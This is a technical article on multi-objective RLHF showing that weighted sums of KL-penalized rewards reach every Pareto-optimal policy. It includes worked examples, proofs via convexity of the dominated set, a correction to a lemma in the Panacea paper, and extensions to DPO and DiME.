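# Why weighted sums of rewards reach every Pareto-optimal policy in KL-regularized fine-tuning

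## Several rewards, one model and a penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of techniques for adjusting a language model after its initial training, using scores that stand in for human judgement. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more probable. Developers usually care about several qualities at once, and these can conflict. For example, they may want responses to be both helpful and harmless, but a user may ask for instructions that could hurt someone. In multi-objective fine-tuning, developers score each aim separately and look for models that trade the aims off well. The simplest method is to train on a weighted sum of the scores. A standard warning in optimization theory is that weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises,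 whatever the weights. Researchers disagree on whether this warning applies to language models fine-tuned with a penalty for drifting from their starting point, and the answer depends on fairly elementary geometry.

An early example of conflicting aims comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The developers prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A single reward score had to represent all three qualities. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each labeler's judgement is a weighted sum of the same underlying rewards, but with different weights, training on the pooled judgements aims at the average of those weights, and the resulting model may suit none of the labelers. Keeping a separate score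 for each quality leaves the choice of weights open.

### A choice with one step

In each round of training, the model receives a prompt x and samples a complete response y. Several reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, each give the response a score r_i(x, y). One might score helpfulness and another harmlessness. The next round starts with an unrelated prompt. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and training fitted the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores gave the log odds of a labeler preferring the first to the second.

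Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. An agent observes a context, takes one action and collects a reward. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) treats the prompt as the context and the response as the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can change the state in which the next action is taken, as when a controller balances a pole by pushing the cart beneath it. In the standard RLHF setup, the model's response has no influence on the next prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this absence of state transitions among the main differences between the two.

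A language model makes hundreds of choices per response, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), but treating the response as a single action loses nothing so long as the reward depends only on the prompt and the finished response. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the complete response, and any distribution over complete responses can be broken down into token-by-token probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both views, token by token and response by response, and notes that the dynamics between tokens are deterministic, because a new token simply lengthens the text. The single-action view fits less well when a model holds a long conversation or runs tools and reads the results, because new information then arrives between its outputs. Lambert allows for such cases as problems with a longer horizon.

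### Policies, rewards and the price of drift

A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over complete responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a language model the same way. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt, while a stochastic policy may randomize. The raw reward R_i(π) is the policy's expected score on reward i, over both the prompts and the responses it draws.

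Training on raw reward alone tends to go wrong, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes how reward maximization can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage of fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the movement:

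K(π) = average over prompts x of Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The logarithm is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model and negative for those that are less likely. The total is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. InstructGPT's developers applied the penalty token by token, which gives the same expected total because the tokens' log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response.

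A number β, the penalty strength, multiplies K before the subtraction from reward. The penalized reward is therefore

J_i(π) = R_i(π) − β K(π)

and β works as a price on drift. A large β holds the policy near the reference model and a small one leaves more room to chase reward. The size of β means little apart from the scale of the rewards. Zhong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.02 in their RLHF experiments and multiplied the outputs of their own reward models by five to match the scale of another group's. Multiplying every reward by five has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by five. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, set β to 0.05 when they trained a model of half a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for the quality of the summary and another for its faithfulness to the facts.

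The penalty also rules out any response to which the reference model gives probability zero, because a policy that gives it positive probability has infinite K. Fine-tuning under the penalty can therefore only redistribute probability among responses that the reference model could already produce. The penalty is conventional in RLHF, but other kinds of reinforcement learning on language models sometimes omit it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the KL term on the grounds that such a model can move far from its starting point during training and need not be kept close to it.

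### Pareto-optimal policies and weighted sums

With several rewards, usually no policy is best on all of them. One policy dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective vectors that Pareto-optimal policies achieve. Both definitions depend on the list of objectives and the set of permitted policies, so switching from raw to penalized rewards, or from deterministic to stochastic policies, may change the front.

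A weighted sum, or linear scalarization, turns the list into a single objective. One chooses nonnegative weights w_1, w_2 and so on, which sum to one, and looks for the policy that maximizes Σ w_i J_i. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, weight the raw rewards and subtract the penalty once at the end, whereas Zhong and colleagues build the penalty into every objective. The two forms are identical because the weights sum to one:

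Σ w_i (R_i − βK) = Σ w_i R_i − βK

Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards is thus ordinary single-reward fine-tuning, with the sum as the reward and the penalty unchanged. Developers can use their existing software and repeat the run with different weights to get a range of models. If varying the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, they don't need a more complex objective to reach them all.

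### Three responses to one prompt

In an invented example, a single prompt has only three possible responses. Response A earns (1, 0), the maximum on the first reward and nothing on the second. Response B earns (0, 1), and response C is a compromise that earns (0.4, 0.4). The reference model gives each response probability 1/3. The table lists five possible policies.

| Policy | R_1 | R_2 | K (nats) |
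|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| A or B, each with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| The reference model | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

If we ignore the penalty and compare only the three single responses, neither A nor B dominates C. A scores higher than C on the first reward but lower on the second, and B does the opposite. Someone restricted to deterministic policies would count C as Pareto-optimal and might well prefer it to A or B.

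Yet no weights select C. With weight w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so either A or B beats C at every setting. At even weights, for example, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. On a plot of the two rewards, C lies below the straight line from A to B. A response earning (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line, and even weights would select it. The standard warning is about this failure, and it is correct for a choice among three fixed options.

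A language model has more options than that, because it can randomize. If it answers with A half the time and B half the time, its expected rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.1 higher than C on both rewards. Always answering with C is therefore a dominated policy, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. Even the reference model, before any fine-tuning, does better than C, with about 0.47 on each reward. These are averages, however. Each response from the even mixture still scores zero on one of the two rewards, and expected rewards don't capture the goal of someone who wants to avoid that.

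If the policy can randomize and there is still no penalty, the Pareto front consists of all mixtures of A and B, which form a straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Weighted sums reach this front only in a weak sense. Any w above 0.5 gives pure A, and any w below 0.5 gives pure B. At exactly 0.5, every mixture scores 0.5, so the objective doesn't favour the even mixture over the others. A sweep over weights would probably return the two extremes and, at best, one arbitrary point between them.

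The penalty changes this, because mixtures drift less from the reference model. Always giving A or always giving B has a KL divergence of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, while the even mixture has one of ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that the policy that maximizes reward alone is typically deterministic, while the one that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty is stochastic. How much drift is worthwhile depends on β. At β = 0.05, the even mixture has a penalized reward of 0.480 on each objective, compared with 0.467 for the reference model. At β = 0.1, its penalized reward falls to 0.459, so the reference model is better than that particular mixture.

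### The claim and its premises

For any fixed penalty strength β > 0 and any policy that is Pareto-optimal in the penalized rewards, there exist weights for which that policy maximizes the weighted sum of those rewards. The proof uses the geometry of convex sets and three facts about the setting.

Expected reward is linear in the policy. If a new policy draws each response from π_a with probability λ and from π_b otherwise, its raw reward on each objective is λ R_i(π_a) + (1 − λ) R_i(π_b), the weighted average of the two. Averaging the parameters of two networks is a different operation and does not guarantee this result.

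The coin toss helps only if the mixture is a permitted policy, so the claim also needs every distribution over responses to be available, or at least every distribution with finite K. Zhong and colleagues state this as an assumption about what their model can represent. The three-response case suggests why the assumption matters. If only deterministic policies are allowed, C is back on the front, but no weights can reach it.

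The remaining premise is that the KL penalty is convex, so a mixture's K is never more than the corresponding average of K over the policies being mixed. In the example, the average for A and B is 1.10 nats, and the mixture's K is 0.41 nats. Linearity and convexity together imply that randomizing between two policies achieves at least the average of their separate values on every penalized reward.

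None of these premises is unusual, but published papers contradict each other on the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues state a theorem that weighted sums recover the entire front, and Jiang and colleagues argue that, in a class of problems that includes KL-regularized ones, every Pareto-optimal point is the solution for some weights. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues hold instead that fixed weights provably miss parts of the front and that this limitation is especially serious for language models. A footnote in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the condition at issue: linear scalarization recovers the full front when the front is convex.

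## Which set of rewards is convex

That condition does not specify which set must be convex. Each policy has a vector of raw rewards (R_1, R_2, …) and a vector of penalized rewards (J_1, J_2, …), so the permitted policies give two sets of vectors. Only the set of raw reward vectors is guaranteed to be convex, although at least one published proof contains the claim that the penalized set is convex too. Weighted sums still reach every Pareto-optimal policy, because this result requires only a weaker property that the set of penalized reward vectors does have.

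### Raw rewards mix exactly

Tossing a coin for each prompt, to choose π_a with probability λ and π_b otherwise, amounts to following a single policy:

π_λ(y|x) = λ π_a(y|x) + (1 − λ) π_b(y|x)

Its raw reward on objective i is the average over prompts of Σ_y π_λ(y|x) r_i(x, y). Substituting the line above and splitting the sum gives the relation stated earlier:

R_i(π_λ) = λ R_i(π_a) + (1 − λ) R_i(π_b)

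The equality is exact because a response's score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on how often the policy gives it. The same λ applies to every objective, so the mixture's reward vector lies on the straight segment between the reward vectors of the two policies being mixed. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the mixtures cover the whole segment. The set of raw reward vectors is therefore convex, and the argument doesn't use the KL penalty.

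With a single prompt, this set is the smallest convex set that contains the reward vectors of the individual responses. For the three responses in the earlier example, it is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With many prompts, each prompt has its own convex set. The raw set then consists of all averages of one point from each prompt's set, weighted by how often each prompt occurs.

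The coin chooses between whole responses, and tossing a new coin for each token would give a different policy. Suppose π_a always writes "yes yes" and π_b always writes "no no", and each would write the same second word whatever the first word was. The even mixture writes "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half. A model that averaged the policies' next-token probabilities at each step would write "yes no" or "no yes" half the time, which neither policy ever does. To reproduce the mixture token by token, a model has to weight each policy's next-token probabilities in proportion to λ or 1 − λ times the probability that the policy would have written the text so far.

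As before, the mixture must itself be a permitted policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision-making under uncertain models, therefore considers separately for each class of policies whether some scalarization can find all its Pareto-optimal members. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a bandit example in which deterministic policies fail in the same way as with response C. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for randomized policies, the raw set is also convex in decision processes with finitely many states and actions.

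### A mixture drifts less than the average

The penalty behaves differently, because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. If the reference model gives a response probability q and the policy gives it probability t, that response contributes t ln(t/q) to the KL divergence. The second derivative of this expression with respect to t is 1/t, which is positive, so its graph curves upwards. Its value at an average of two probabilities is therefore at most the average of its two values. Adding up the responses and averaging over the prompts preserves the inequality:

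K(π_λ) ≤ λ K(π_a) + (1 − λ) K(π_b)

If two policies have finite K, any mixture of them therefore does too, so the penalty never excludes a mixture of allowed policies.

The difference between the two sides has a simple form. Call it I. Expanding the logarithms and cancelling the reference model leaves

I = λ KL(π_a ‖ π_λ) + (1 − λ) KL(π_b ‖ π_λ)

where each KL term is the divergence of one component from the mixture, averaged over prompts. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the coin and the response. It measures how much, on average, someone who knows the prompt learns about the coin from seeing the response. If π_a and π_b have identical distributions, the response reveals nothing and I is zero. If the two policies never give the same response, the response reveals the coin completely, and I equals the coin's entropy, which is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.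 This accounts for the gap between 1.10 and 0.41 nats in the three-response example.

Subtracting β times the divergence from the raw reward gives

J_i(π_λ) = λ J_i(π_a) + (1 − λ) J_i(π_b) + β I

Each penalized reward is thus a concave function of the policy, so a mixture of policies scores at least as high as the average of its components. It exceeds that average by the same amount, βI, on every objective.

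Jiang and colleagues describe KL-regularized problems with several rewards as generally nonconvex in the policy, but their description covers processes in which an action can affect later states. In those processes, the policy influences both how often a state comes up and what happens there, and the product of the two need not be concave. Jiang and colleagues recover convexity by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which records how often each state and action occur together. In the one-step setting, the frequency of a prompt–response pair is π(y|x) times the frequency of the prompt, which the policy cannot change. The two descriptions then differ only by fixed factors, and the objective is concave in either. However, the concavity of each objective in the policy does not make the set of objective vectors convex.

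### A midpoint that no policy reaches

An example with two responses shows the difference. Response A has rewards (1, 0), response B has rewards (0, 1), the reference model gives each probability 1/2, and β is 0.5. A policy is then determined by a single number p, the probability of giving A. The table shows five cases.

| Probability of A | R_1 | R_2 | K (nats) | J_1 | J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
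| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.653 | −0.347 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.685 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.685 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | −0.347 | 0.653 |

The midpoint between the penalized rewards of "always A" and "always B" is (0.153, 0.153). No policy achieves exactly these scores, so the set of penalized reward vectors is not convex. The same penalty is subtracted from both rewards, so J_1 − J_2 = R_1 − R_2 = 2p − 1. The two scores are therefore equal only when p = 1/2, and that policy scores (0.5, 0.5). This is 0.347 above the midpoint on each objective, which equals β ln 2 and matches the surplus formula.

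On a plot of J_1 against J_2, the achievable vectors form a single curve that bulges up and to the right. A line segment between two points on the curve passes through vectors that no policy achieves. This is harmless because, for each of these vectors, some policy achieves a better one.

The ends of the curve aren't on the Pareto front. The policy with p = 0.75 does better than "always A" on both objectives, because raising p from 0.75 to 1 adds more KL penalty than reward. Setting the derivative of J_1 to zero shows that J_1 rises until ln(p/(1 − p)) equals 1/β, which here means p ≈ 0.88. By symmetry, J_2 peaks at p ≈ 0.12. Between these values, raising one score lowers the other, so the front is the part of the curve from p ≈ 0.12 to p ≈ 0.88. People often call a front of this shape convex, by which they mean that the region below it is convex, since a curved line is never a convex set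 itself.

### Adding the dominated points

That region, the enlarged set D, contains every achievable vector of penalized rewards and every vector that is no better than an achievable one on any objective. Formally, a vector v belongs to D when some policy π has J_i(π) ≥ v_i for every i. Grasmair, in course notes on optimization, describes the same construction for a single point, using costs instead of rewards. In two dimensions, the points that are no better than a given point fill the quadrant above it and to its right. With rewards, the quadrant extends down and to the left, and D is the union of the quadrants whose upper-right corners are the achievable vectors.

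D is convex. Suppose u and v belong to D, so that u is no better than J(π_a) and v is no better than J(π_b) for some policies π_a and π_b. Averaging preserves the inequality on each objective, so λu + (1 − λ)v is no better than λJ(π_a) + (1 − λ)J(π_b). That average is no better than J(π_λ), because the penalized rewards are concave. So λu + (1 − λ)v is no better than an achievable vector, which puts it in D. The argument works for any number of objectives and only requires the mixture π_λ to score at least the average on each one.

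Enlarging the set to D does not change the front. One half of the proof shows that every point on the original front is also on the front of D. Suppose J(π) is on the original front but some vector d in D dominates it. By the definition of D, some achievable vector J(π′) is at least as good as d on every objective, so J(π′) also dominates J(π). This contradicts J(π) being on the original front.

The other half of the argument shows that D has no Pareto-optimal points that the achievable set lacks. Suppose d is in D and nothing in D dominates it. Some achievable J(π′) is at least as good as d on every objective. J(π′) is also in D, so it must equal d, or it would dominate d. Therefore d is achievable, and nothing in the achievable set dominates it, because that set is contained in D.

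In the two-response example, D consists of the points on or below the front, the points directly below its right-hand end, and the points directly to the left of its upper end. The boundary of D runs straight down from the right-hand end, at (0.717, −0.045). Points on this part of the boundary below the end have the same first reward as the end but a lower second reward, so they are not on the front.

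With nonnegative weights, the maximum weighted sum over D is also the same as the maximum over the policies. Each added point is no better than some policy's reward vector on any objective, so it cannot have a higher weighted sum.

The same reasoning applies to some goals that are not weighted sums. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) subtracts the same KL term from each reward, collects the results into one vector, and looks for the policy whose vector is closest to a convex target set. If the target set contains a vector, it also contains every better one, so raising a reward never increases the distance to the set. The distance for a mixture of policies is therefore at most the average of the distances for the policies in it. This search is a convex problem in the policy, even though the vectors that policies can achieve need not form a convex set.

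### The coin toss in Panacea's proof

Zhong and colleagues prove their theorem for Panacea, a method that trains one model to take the weights as input and adapt its behavior to them. They assume that, for every choice of weights, the model can represent any probability distribution over responses and can reach the maximum of the corresponding objective. They conclude that training on randomly drawn weights recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every preference.

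The proof for weighted sums constructs a policy that follows π_a with some probability and π_b otherwise, which the second assumption allows. It uses this mixture to argue that the set of objective vectors is convex. Convexity implies that each point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. Finally, if the trained model were suboptimal on a set of weights with positive probability, its average objective would be below the maximum, so it can be suboptimal only on a set of weights with probability zero.

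The mistake is in the second step, where the lemma states that, for any two achievable objective vectors and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, some policy achieves exactly their weighted average. The two-response example refutes this, because (0.653, −0.347) and (−0.347, 0.653) are achievable but their midpoint is not.

Zhong and colleagues adapted the argument from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), where it is correct. That paper studies linear networks that predict several quantities at once and shows that, when the networks are too narrow to fit them all, weighted sums generally miss part of the front. As a remedy, it proposes choosing between two networks at random, using the first if a random number S, uniform between 0 and 1, is at most t, and the second otherwise. The loss is the squared error of the selected network's prediction, so the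 expected loss is exactly t times the first network's loss plus 1 − t times the second's, for the same reason that raw rewards mix exactly.

In Panacea's version, S selects between two language-model policies, and the proof again splits the expected objective according to which one S selects. But the RLHF objective contains the logarithm of π(y|x), and the proof uses π_a(y|x) there when S selects π_a and π_b(y|x) when S selects π_b. In both cases it should use the mixture's probability of y, which is λπ_a(y|x) + (1 − λ)π_b(y|x). The proof in effect calculates the penalty as if S were known, which gives the average of the two policies' penalties. The mixture's actual penalty is lower than this average by βI.

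Replacing the lemma's equality with "at least" repairs the step. The mixture scores at least the average on every objective, so the enlarged set D is convex and can replace the set of achievable vectors in the third step. D has the same front as that set and the same maximum for every choice of nonnegative weights, so weighted sums still reach the whole front. The assumptions are as strong as before, and the fourth step does not change.

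Lu, Herman and Yu handle a closely related problem correctly. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as their entropy, to every reward. With n possible responses and a uniform reference model, K equals ln n minus the entropy, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty differ only by a constant. Their proof first lets an agent choose a distribution by lottery and then draw an action from it, with the bonus calculated from the chosen distribution. In this larger problem, a lottery's score on each reward is exactly the probability-weighted average of its distributions' scores, as Panacea's lemma requires, so the set of values is convex. The proof then replaces the lottery with its average distribution and shows that this raises the weighted score, so the best policy never needs a lottery.

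The numerical error in Panacea's lemma is small at typical penalty strengths. For two policies, I is at most ln 2 however long the responses are. At the coefficient of 0.02 that Zhong and colleagues used for RLHF, a mixture's penalized reward therefore exceeds the average by at most 0.014.

The lemma also covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), but only supervised fine-tuning allows the same repair. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to example responses. Because the logarithm is concave, a coin-toss mixture of two policies again scores at least as high as the average of their scores. DPO trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and a coin-toss mixture can score below the average. Suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair the same probability and β is 1. The DPO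 objective is then the logarithm of the preferred response's share of the pair's total probability. If π_a gives each response probability 0.5, it scores −0.693. If π_b gives the preferred response 0.01 and the rejected one 0.0001, it scores −0.010. The average is −0.352, but the even mixture scores −0.683 because nearly all of the pair's probability comes from π_a.

For DPO, a different kind of mixture works. It multiplies π_a(y|x) raised to the power λ by π_b(y|x) raised to the power 1 − λ, and rescales the products to sum to one. If both policies give the responses positive probability, the log odds between any two responses under the new policy are the weighted average of their log odds under π_a and π_b. The DPO objective is concave in those log odds, so on every objective the new policy scores at least as high as the weighted average of the two policies' scores. The enlarged set is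 therefore convex for DPO too, and the rest of the argument applies unchanged.

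## Why every Pareto-optimal policy is a weighted tilt

Because D is convex, we can prove the claim about weighted sums in two steps. We first find weights for an arbitrary point on the front, then work out which policy is optimal for those weights. This policy is always the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the weighted reward. Conversely, every policy of that form is Pareto-optimal.

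### From a point on the front to a set of weights

Take any Pareto-optimal policy π* and write v* for its vector of penalized rewards. No policy beats π* on every objective at once, so D contains no vector that exceeds v* in every coordinate. Adding any positive amount to every coordinate of v* therefore gives a vector outside D, so v* lies on the boundary of D.

The supporting hyperplane theorem applies to any boundary point of a convex set. It guarantees a flat surface through the point that has the whole set on one side. With two rewards the surface is a line, and with three it is a plane. In symbols, there are coefficients w_1, w_2 and so on, not all zero, such that

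Σ w_i v_i ≤ Σ w_i v*_i for every v in D

None of these coefficients can be negative. D contains every vector worse than v*, so lowering coordinate i of v* by any amount t > 0 gives a vector in D. For that vector the inequality reduces to −t w_i ≤ 0, which would fail if w_i were negative. The coefficients therefore have a positive sum, and dividing each one by that sum gives weights that sum to one.

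Since D contains every achievable vector, π* maximizes, over all policies, the weighted sum of penalized rewards w·R(π) − βK(π), where w·R stands for Σ w_i R_i.

In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the policy that gives A with probability 0.75 has penalized rewards of (0.685, 0.185). The supporting line at this point has weights (0.775, 0.225). Every vector on the line has a weighted sum of 0.572, and every other policy has a lower one. The slope of the line gives the trade-off between the two penalized rewards near this point, where raising J_1 by 0.01 requires lowering J_2 by about 0.034.

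Ehrgott's lecture slides *Multiobjective Optimization Theory* (2007) credit the theorem behind this step to Geoffrion (1968) and state it for problems in which the set of achievable vectors is itself convex. KL-regularized fine-tuning does not meet that condition, but the proof sketched in the slides only separates the enlarged set from the vectors that are better on every objective, so it is enough for the enlarged set to be convex. Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yıldırım (2026) state this more general form in *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization*. They minimize costs, so they call the enlarged set the "upper image", and they call a problem convexlike when its upper image is convex.

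### The policy those weights select

For fixed weights, the maximization splits into a separate problem for each prompt, because the policy's choices at one prompt have no effect on its reward or drift at another. Write w·r(x, y) for the weighted reward of response y. The weighted tilt is

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( w·r(x, y)/β ) / Z_w(x)

where Z_w(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( w·r(x, y)/β ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

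w·r(x, y) = β ln( π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z_w(x)

Substituting the right-hand side for the weighted reward cancels the reference model. At each prompt, the objective of any policy π with finite K becomes

β ln Z_w(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_w(·|x) )

The policy now appears only in the last term, which is zero for the tilt and negative for every other policy, so the tilt is the only maximizer. Policies that differ only on prompts that never occur count as the same. Any other policy's objective value is below the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from the tilt.

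π* maximizes the weighted objective for its weights, and the tilt is the only policy that does, so π* is the tilt. Two different policies therefore cannot reach the same point on the Pareto front.

This derivation also shows that a maximizer exists if Z_w(x) is finite, which is true whenever the rewards are bounded. Convexity alone does not guarantee a maximizer. Eichfelder and colleagues give an example with the costs x_1² − x_2² and x_1, where the upper image is the entire plane and therefore convex, but the weighted sum has no optimum for any choice of weights.

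In the example with three responses, equal weights give a weighted reward of 0.5 for A and B and 0.4 for C. With β = 0.5, the exponentials are e¹ = 2.718 for A and B and e^0.8 = 2.226 for C. The reference model gives the three responses equal probability, so dividing by the total of 7.662 gives the tilt, with probabilities of about (0.355, 0.355, 0.290). The tilt's penalized reward is 0.469 on each objective, compared with 0.297 for the even mixture of A and B. The difference of 0.172 is β times the mixture's divergence from the tilt, which is 0.343 nats.

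"Always C" is a poor policy, but the tilt still gives C a substantial probability because removing it would add more penalty than reward. For the same reason, when all the weight is on the first reward, the tilt is (0.696, 0.094, 0.210), and B has a probability of 9% even though its weighted reward is zero.

The formula also applies outside language models. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives it for one step of policy improvement in general reinforcement learning, with the policy from the previous step in place of the reference model. Such a step holds fixed the frequency of each state and the estimated value of each action, which makes it a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. The standard warning that linear scalarization cannot always find optimal solutions, which the paper repeats, therefore doesn't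 apply to a single step of this kind.

### Every tilt is Pareto-optimal

Conversely, every tilt π_w is Pareto-optimal. Suppose some policy π′ dominated π_w, so that J_i(π′) ≥ J_i(π_w) on every objective, with strict inequality on at least one. Because the weights are nonnegative, the weighted sum for π′ would be at least as high as the sum for π_w. But π_w is the only maximizer of that sum, so π′ would have to equal π_w, which contradicts the strict inequality.

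This proof allows some weights to be zero, and uniqueness matters most in that case. Suppose there were no KL penalty and two responses had rewards (1, 0) and (1, 0.3). With all the weight on the first reward, they tie, so an optimizer could return the first response even though the second dominates it. Such a solution is only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no policy beats it on every objective at once. Ehrgott's slides show that any optimum for nonnegative weights is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, and that a unique optimum is Pareto-optimal. The KL penalty makes every optimum unique, so every weakly Pareto-optimal policy is also Pareto-optimal.

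If every weight is positive, the optimum is also properly Pareto-optimal in Geoffrion's sense. This stronger property means that no change of policy can bring an arbitrarily large gain on one objective relative to the losses on the others. A tilt with a zero weight can lack this property. In the two-response example, putting all the weight on the first reward gives A a probability of 0.881, which maximizes J_1. Lowering this probability by 0.01 would raise J_2 by about 0.020 and lower J_1 by only about 0.0002. Halving the step roughly doubles the ratio of gain to loss, which grows without limit as the step shrinks. The policy at this end of the front is still Pareto-optimal, but few developers would want to use it.

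The converse also lets one search for the weights whose optimum scores best on an additional objective. Every candidate is already Pareto-optimal, so the search needs no separate check. *ParetoM³* (2026) takes this approach, using the corresponding fact about strongly convex costs, whose curvature never falls below some positive amount.

### One set of weights for all prompts

The Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the weighted tilts. We can therefore test any policy by computing β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each response. The policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if this quantity equals a weighted sum of the rewards, with the same weights at every prompt, plus a constant that may vary with the prompt.

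A policy that uses different weights at different prompts can fail to be Pareto-optimal, even if it is optimal for some weights at each prompt separately. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has the responses A and B from the earlier example, and β is 0.5. One policy puts all the weight on the first reward at one prompt and on the second reward at the other. Its penalized rewards, averaged over both prompts, are (0.336, 0.336). The reference model scores (0.5, 0.5) and so dominates it. Both have the same average raw rewards, but the policy with different weights is also penalized for drifting from the reference model. A developer who wants the weights to depend on the type of prompt therefore has a different set of objectives, such as a separate average for each type.

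The Pareto-optimal policies form a connected set because the formula changes continuously with the weights. The possible weights form a line segment for two rewards and a triangle for three, and a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set. Gradually changing the weights therefore leads from any Pareto-optimal policy to any other without leaving the front. *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (Hamada, Hayano and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for smooth, strongly convex costs on Euclidean space. In that setting, the map from weights to optima is continuous and covers the whole Pareto set, but it need not be one-to-one. The same is true of tilts. For example, if a third reward is the average of the first two, putting all the weight on it selects the same policy as splitting the weight evenly between the other two.

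Tossing a coin to choose between two tilts usually gives a policy that is off the Pareto front. In the three-response example, an even coin toss between the tilt for the first reward alone and the tilt for the second alone gives probabilities of (0.395, 0.395, 0.210). Its penalized reward on each objective is 0.460, which is higher than the average of its two components, as concavity requires, but lower than the 0.469 from the tilt with equal weights. The geometric mixing that worked for DPO stays on the front, because multiplying powers of two tilts and rescaling gives the tilt whose weights are the average of theirs.

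Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose an algorithm, DiME, that mixes the tilted policies instead of the rewards. It computes a separate tilt for each objective, each with its own temperature (the counterpart of β), then fits one policy to them by minimizing the weighted sum of the KL divergences from the tilts to that policy. If the policy can represent any distribution, the minimizer is exactly the coin-toss mixture. With equal weights and both temperatures at 0.5, one step of DiME in the three-response example would return the policy that scores 0.460. DiME's advantage is that if each temperature adjusts to keep its tilt within a fixed distance of the current policy, multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the result, whereas in a weighted sum it increases that reward's influence.

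### What the penalty adds to convexity

Even without the penalty, the set of raw reward vectors is convex, so the supporting hyperplane theorem also provides weights for every policy that is Pareto-optimal in raw reward. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for decision processes with discounted rewards: the achievable set is a convex polytope, so for each point on the convex front, some choice of weights recovers it. The paper adds that a strongly concave term like Lu, Herman and Yu's stabilizes training but leaves the optimization target linear.

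That is correct about which points have weights, but without a penalty, training with the weights that make a point optimal may not favor that point. The table shows how the penalty changes this in the three-response example, listing probabilities in the order A, B, C.

| Penalty strength β | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.355, 0.355, 0.290) | (0.427, 0.286, 0.286) |
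| 0.05 | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) | (0.965, 0.018, 0.018) |
| 0 | any mixture of A and B | always A |

In the bottom row, policies tie at equal weights. In the other rows, each choice of weights has a single optimal policy because K is strictly convex. Convexity also ensures that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how the tilt concentrates on the responses with the highest weighted reward as β shrinks towards zero. If several responses tie, the tilt divides the probability among them in the same proportions as the reference model. With equal weights, it therefore approaches the even mixture of A and B. If the reference model made A twice as likely as B, it would approach a mixture with two thirds on A.

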